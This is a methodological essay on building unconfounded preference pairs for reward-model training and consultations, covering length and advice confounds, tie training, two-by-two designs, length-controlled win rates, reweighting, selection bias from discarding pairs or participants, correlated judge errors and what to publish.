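Some pairs aren't worth repairing. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), a study of how to correct biased reward models, left out 2,504 of 77,012 training pairs because the software had cut the texts off before the end of the prompt, making the two texts in each pair identical. More often, a designer discards a pair because writing a new one is quicker than fixing the old one.

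A confounded pair can still be useful if it is described accurately. The designer could relabel the original pesto pair as "admits doubt, gives advice and is eight words longer". People still preferred B, and the pair can go into a general preference dataset or a later statistical analysis. But a reward model is trained only on the two texts and the choice, so the new label doesn't stop it from learning to favour advice. The pair should stay out of any training set meant to teach the principle, unless other pairs in that set separate doubt from advice.

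### Balancing and ties

One way to separate the effects of doubt and advice is to include the advice in the doubtful response in half the pairs and in the plain response in the other half. In the simple model with d points for doubt and a points for advice, the doubtful response's margin above 50% is d + a in the first half and d − a in the second, so the votes determine both. Suppose the doubtful response wins 65% of the votes when it includes the advice and 45% when the plain response does. The average is five percentage points above 50%, which suggests that doubt is worth about five points, and half the difference between the two results suggests that advice is worth about ten.

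As with length, the designer has to balance the advice within each topic as well as overall. Even then, the advice will affect individual votes, and a rough balance may not be enough for training. According to research that Wang, Donoway and Murfet cite, the longer response is preferred in only 56% to 63% of pairs in public preference datasets, yet reward models trained on such data develop a strong link between length and reward.

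Tie training achieves a similar separation by adding pairs instead of rearranging them. The developer writes two equally good responses that differ only in the unwanted attribute and labels the pair a tie. In the pesto example, both responses might admit doubt while only one says "Check the jar". The tie trains the reward model to set a to zero, and the original pair then determines d. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) reports that a small, well-chosen subset of ties reduces reliance on unwanted features about as much as a larger random subset.

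In a consultation, a designer who labels the pair a tie is deciding for the participants that the two responses have "equal value", when they may well want advice about the jar. Participants should vote on such pairs first, and the designer should use the tie label only if the votes split about evenly.

### Four responses instead of two

Length is harder to balance when the principle is to admit doubt, because the admission takes words. A two-by-two design deals with this by writing a short and a long version of each response:

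| | No admission of doubt | Admission of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Short | "Five days in the fridge." (5 words) | "Five days in the fridge, but I'm not certain." (9 words) |
| Long | "Opened pesto keeps for five days in the fridge." (9 words) | "Opened pesto keeps for five days in the fridge, but I'm not certain." (13 words) |

The bottom row is the repaired pesto pair, so the designer only has to write the top row. They do this by deleting the same four words from both responses, which only repeat the user's question. The admission of doubt is also four words long, so the short response with doubt and the long one without it have the same number of words.

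Suppose different groups of participants vote on five of the possible pairs, with these invented results:

| Comparison | Share choosing the first response |
|---|---|
| Long with doubt or long without | 50% |
| Short with doubt or short without | 50% |
| Long without doubt or short without | 60% |
| Long with doubt or short with | 60% |
| Short with doubt or long without (both nine words) | 40% |

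A consultation that used only the repaired pair would have found that people don't care whether the AI admits doubt. The other comparisons suggest that people mildly dislike doubt and mildly like longer answers, and that the two preferences cancel out. On the Bradley–Terry scale, 60% corresponds to a difference of +0.4 and 40% to −0.4. Adding "but I'm not certain" makes the answer four words longer, which adds 0.4, and expresses doubt, which subtracts 0.4.

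A real consultation could produce this pattern. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that human raters in preference datasets are biased against expressions of uncertainty and less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text.

The design also shows whether length has the same effect when the answers express doubt as when they don't. If the long version won 60% of the votes when neither answer expressed doubt but only 45% when both did, people might find a long, hesitant answer rambling, and no single figure would describe the effect of length. Detecting such a difference takes many votes. Even with 400 votes on each comparison, the margin of error on the gap between the two shares is about seven percentage points.

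The four added words change more than the length. Someone may prefer "Opened pesto keeps for five days in the fridge" because it is a full sentence. A second set of four responses with different padding would help show whether that is the reason. No arrangement of responses can separate doubt from lower confidence in the five-day figure, or concision from length.

*RM-Bench* crosses correctness with style in the same way on a larger scale. Liu and colleagues produced each right and wrong answer in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting. Pairing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt. In three, the right answer has the longer or more heavily formatted style, in three the styles match, and in three the wrong answer does.

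Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained a reward model and tested it on these comparisons. It picked the right answer 87.6% of the time when style favoured that answer, 70.6% when the styles matched and 42.4% when style favoured the wrong one. Testing it only on the first group would have overstated its accuracy.

One of Liu and colleagues' examples covers three of the four combinations of length and correctness. A reward model scored a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat 4.48, the same sentence with one crucial word wrong 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong sentence 4.66. At least for that sentence, adding length raised the score by 0.19, while correcting the error raised it by only 0.01. The example lacks a longer correct response, which would have shown whether length adds as much to the score of a correct answer.

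### Adjusting the results statistically

If people have already voted on a confounded set, the remaining option is to estimate what they would have chosen without the confound. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for the judge model in AlpacaEval, which favours long answers. Leaving out a term for the difficulty of each question, their regression is

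P(response preferred) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(difference in length / s))

Here θ is the advantage unrelated to length, φ is the strength of the preference for length, and s is the standard deviation of the length differences. The tanh function levels off, so the hundredth extra word matters less than the tenth. After fitting the regression to the judge's choices, Dubois and colleagues set the length difference to zero and recalculated the win rate.

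The correction was tested by telling models to be brief or detailed. A version of GPT-4 won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to be as detailed as possible. After the correction, the figures were 41.9% and 51.6%. Some of the remaining gap may be deserved, since concise answers can leave out useful information.

The adjustment works only if length varies separately from the target attribute. If the doubtful response is four words longer in every pair, the tanh term has the same value k every time, and the votes determine only the sum θ + φk, just as the original pesto pair determines only d + a. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues make this point about AlpacaEval, which needs some long and some short answers from every model but doesn't check that it has them. In a consultation, the short responses in the two-by-two design would supply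 this variation.

The regression also has to include every important confound, and length mustn't stand in for quality. Dubois and colleagues tested this by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, sparing those that were much better than the baseline's answers and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to shortness, so the adjusted win rate was 25.9%, although the raw rate was only 3.7%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%. A consultation could have the same problem without any cheating if a careless writer's responses are both short and bad.

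A simpler adjustment is to average two results, one from pairs in which the response that follows the principle is longer and one from pairs in which it is shorter. Both groups need plenty of pairs. When Dubois and colleagues tried this, cutting GPT-4's answers short raised the win rate by 40.8 percentage points, compared with 8.5 under their regression with the penalty.

Adjusting the result of a vote doesn't change the preference labels, so a reward model trained on those labels can still learn to favour length. Wang, Donoway and Murfet estimated how each training pair affected the model's reliance on style, then retrained the model, giving some pairs more weight and others less. Its accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% when style favoured the wrong answer and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% when style favoured the right one. Overall accuracy stayed about the same.

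The same correction greatly reduced accuracy where length was an entailed difference. Some *RM-Bench* prompts sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about how to kill an enemy in a video game. The right response is a full answer and the wrong one is a refusal, which is naturally shorter. The correction lowered accuracy on these prompts from 96.3% to 52.2% when style favoured the right response. The researchers traced much of this fall to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal. The reweighting had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole set. Restoring their weight to 1 reduced the fall from 44.1 points to 13.3 and preserved the gain on the hardest comparisons.

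Designers should sort differences into those that are incidental and those entailed by the principle before correcting any. *One Bias After Another* (2026) sets a suitably modest goal for length. A reward model should stop scoring a wrong answer higher because it is wordier, but it need not ignore length altogether.

### What discarding leaves behind

Discarding failed pairs can change what the consultation measures, even though it seems safer than adjustment because it needs no statistical assumptions. Suppose a designer drafts 50 pairs about food storage and 50 about medicine for the principle "Say when you are unsure". The food pairs are easy to get right, and 45 pass. A medical answer that expresses doubt almost always also tells the user to see a doctor, so only 10 of the medical pairs pass. Medicine falls from half of the original set to 18% of the pairs that remain.

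If participants choose the doubtful response 80% of the time for medicine and 50% for food, they would choose it 65% of the time across the original topics but about 55% of the time across the surviving pairs. The reward model will also be trained on few doubtful responses about medicine, the subject where people most wanted them.

Selection can remove easy prompts as well as hard ones. For their coding questions, Liu and colleagues sampled several answers from GPT-4o and kept only prompts with at least one right and one wrong answer. This removed the prompts GPT-4o always got right and those it always got wrong, leaving 228 of 984. Filters can still be worth using, since CAPS and DCRM both improved training by choosing among pairs. But better test scores don't show that the surviving prompts represent the principle.

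The best remedy is to set a quota for each topic and keep drafting pairs until enough pass. A designer who can't do that can give more weight to each medical pair that passed, which restores 65% in the example. That works only if the ten pairs that passed resemble the 40 that failed. They may not, because they may come from the rare medical questions that don't require a doctor.

### Why participants who fail a check should usually stay

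Discarding pairs before the vote limits the result to the pairs that remain, but the comparison within each of those pairs is still fair. That comparison can become biased if researchers discard people who have already read the responses.

Suppose 1,000 participants vote on the pesto pair and then say which response admitted doubt. Of the 600 who care about doubt, 80% vote for the response that admitted it and 90% answer the question correctly. Of the 400 who don't care, 40% vote for that response and half answer correctly. The true result is 64% for the response that admitted doubt. If the designer drops everyone who answered incorrectly, the result becomes 69%, because people who don't care about doubt are less likely to notice it and so are dropped more often.

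Dropping participants who fail a check is common, and political scientists have counted 59 articles and 36 dissertations that did so. When participants see different texts, dropping those who fail can undo random assignment, because the people who fail after reading one text may differ from those who fail after reading another. Equal failure rates don't prevent this. In a replication of Press, Sagan and Valentino's survey experiment on nuclear weapons, 6.4% of participants failed the check after reading one version of a news article and 7.5% failed after reading another. Women made up 24.9% of those who failed after the first version and 63.7% of those who failed after the second.

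Varaine (2022), in *How Dropping Subjects Who Failed Manipulation Checks Can Bias Your Results*, describes an experiment in which people read a fictional news story about either economic decline or prosperity, then said which it had depicted. Their answers partly reflected what they already believed about the economy. Dropping those who answered incorrectly would therefore tend to leave pessimists in the decline group and optimists in the prosperity group. In this experiment, dropping them produced support for a hypothesis that is probably false.

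*To be or not to be in the sample?* (2020) reports that some accounting researchers recommend removing participants who fail a manipulation check to give a study more statistical power, while others warn that this endangers randomisation.

In *How to Disclose?*, Wang and Liang (2026) ran four experiments on how people react when crowdfunding projects admit to using AI. They excluded 52 of 318 participants for failing the check. In the experiment on emotional tone, 86.8% of those who read the very positive version passed, but only 73.8% of those who read the restrained version did. Wang and Liang report that the results were highly consistent when they included everyone, which is reassuring. But if a quarter of readers find a restrained text very positive, the problem is more likely to be the text than the readers.

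A consultation can still exclude inattentive people, as long as it tests their attention before they see any responses, so that the responses can't affect who passes.

### The order of the checks

The quickest checks should come first, so that the slower ones have fewer pairs to cover. A program can measure every draft in seconds, a judge model can score the pairs that remain, blind raters can read those that pass the judge model, and only pairs that pass all three checks need pilot ratings.

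Suppose a designer has 500 draft pairs, of which 200 are confounded. A check catches 80% of the confounded pairs and wrongly fails 10% of the clean ones. It passes 40 confounded pairs and 270 clean ones, so 13% of the 310 pairs that pass are confounded. The 190 pairs that fail include 30 clean ones, so there is good reason to look at a failed pair before rewriting it.

Now add a second check that is equally accurate. If its errors are independent of the first check's, it passes 8 of the 40 confounded pairs and 243 of the 270 clean ones, and the share of confounded pairs falls to 3%. If it makes exactly the same errors as the first, it passes all 310 and adds nothing. Most real checks will fall between these extremes. When two checks each miss a share m of confounded pairs, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss the same pair with probability

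m² + ρ · m(1 − m)

The same formula gives the share of clean pairs that pass both checks, with 0.9 in place of m.

| Correlation between errors | Confounded pairs left | Clean pairs left | Share confounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 243 | 3% |
| 0.21 | 15 | 249 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 24 | 257 | 9% |
| 1 | 40 | 270 | 13% |

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judge models. They estimate that the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, which matches the usual formula for correlated measurements, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

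Choosing the two best judges may not help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Using a different kind of model doesn't guarantee different errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared general language models with a cheaper type of judge and found that running one after the other brought only small gains.

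Combining different methods, such as a word count and a human reader, is probably better than adding more language model judges, because different methods are less likely to miss the same pairs. The designer can test this by running two checks on the 50 deliberately altered pairs used to validate the judge. If each check misses ten pairs and their errors are independent, about two of the missed pairs should be the same. If eight are the same, the second check adds very little.

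Better drafts can help as much as a second check. If only 50 of the 500 drafts were confounded, a single check would leave 10 among the 415 that pass, or about 2%.

### What to publish

Readers can't judge a set of pairs from the survivors alone. The designer should publish the threshold for each check and the date of fixing it, along with the results for each principle. Invented results for three principles might look like this:

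| Principle | Drafts | Passed as written | Passed after repair | Discarded | Known remaining differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say when you are unsure | 60 | 24 | 20 | 16 (12 medical) | Four to six extra words; the answer seems less reliable |
| Be concise | 60 | 45 | 10 | 5 | Fewer words |
| Do not take political sides | 60 | 15 | 20 | 25 | The partisan response sounds slightly friendlier, within the limit |

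The low pass rate in the last row suggests that the principle is hard to isolate or that people interpret it differently. The 12 medical pairs in the first row are a reason not to assume that the result applies to medicine.

The counts should also add up from one stage to the next. *RM-Bench* started with 519 chat prompts and reports in its text that 183 samples remained after human checking, but its statistics table lists 129. A reader can't tell from those two numbers whether a further filter removed the other 54 or one of the figures is wrong.

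If possible, the designer should also release the discarded pairs, with the reason for discarding each one. Another researcher could then apply a looser threshold, restore some pairs and see whether the result of the vote changes.
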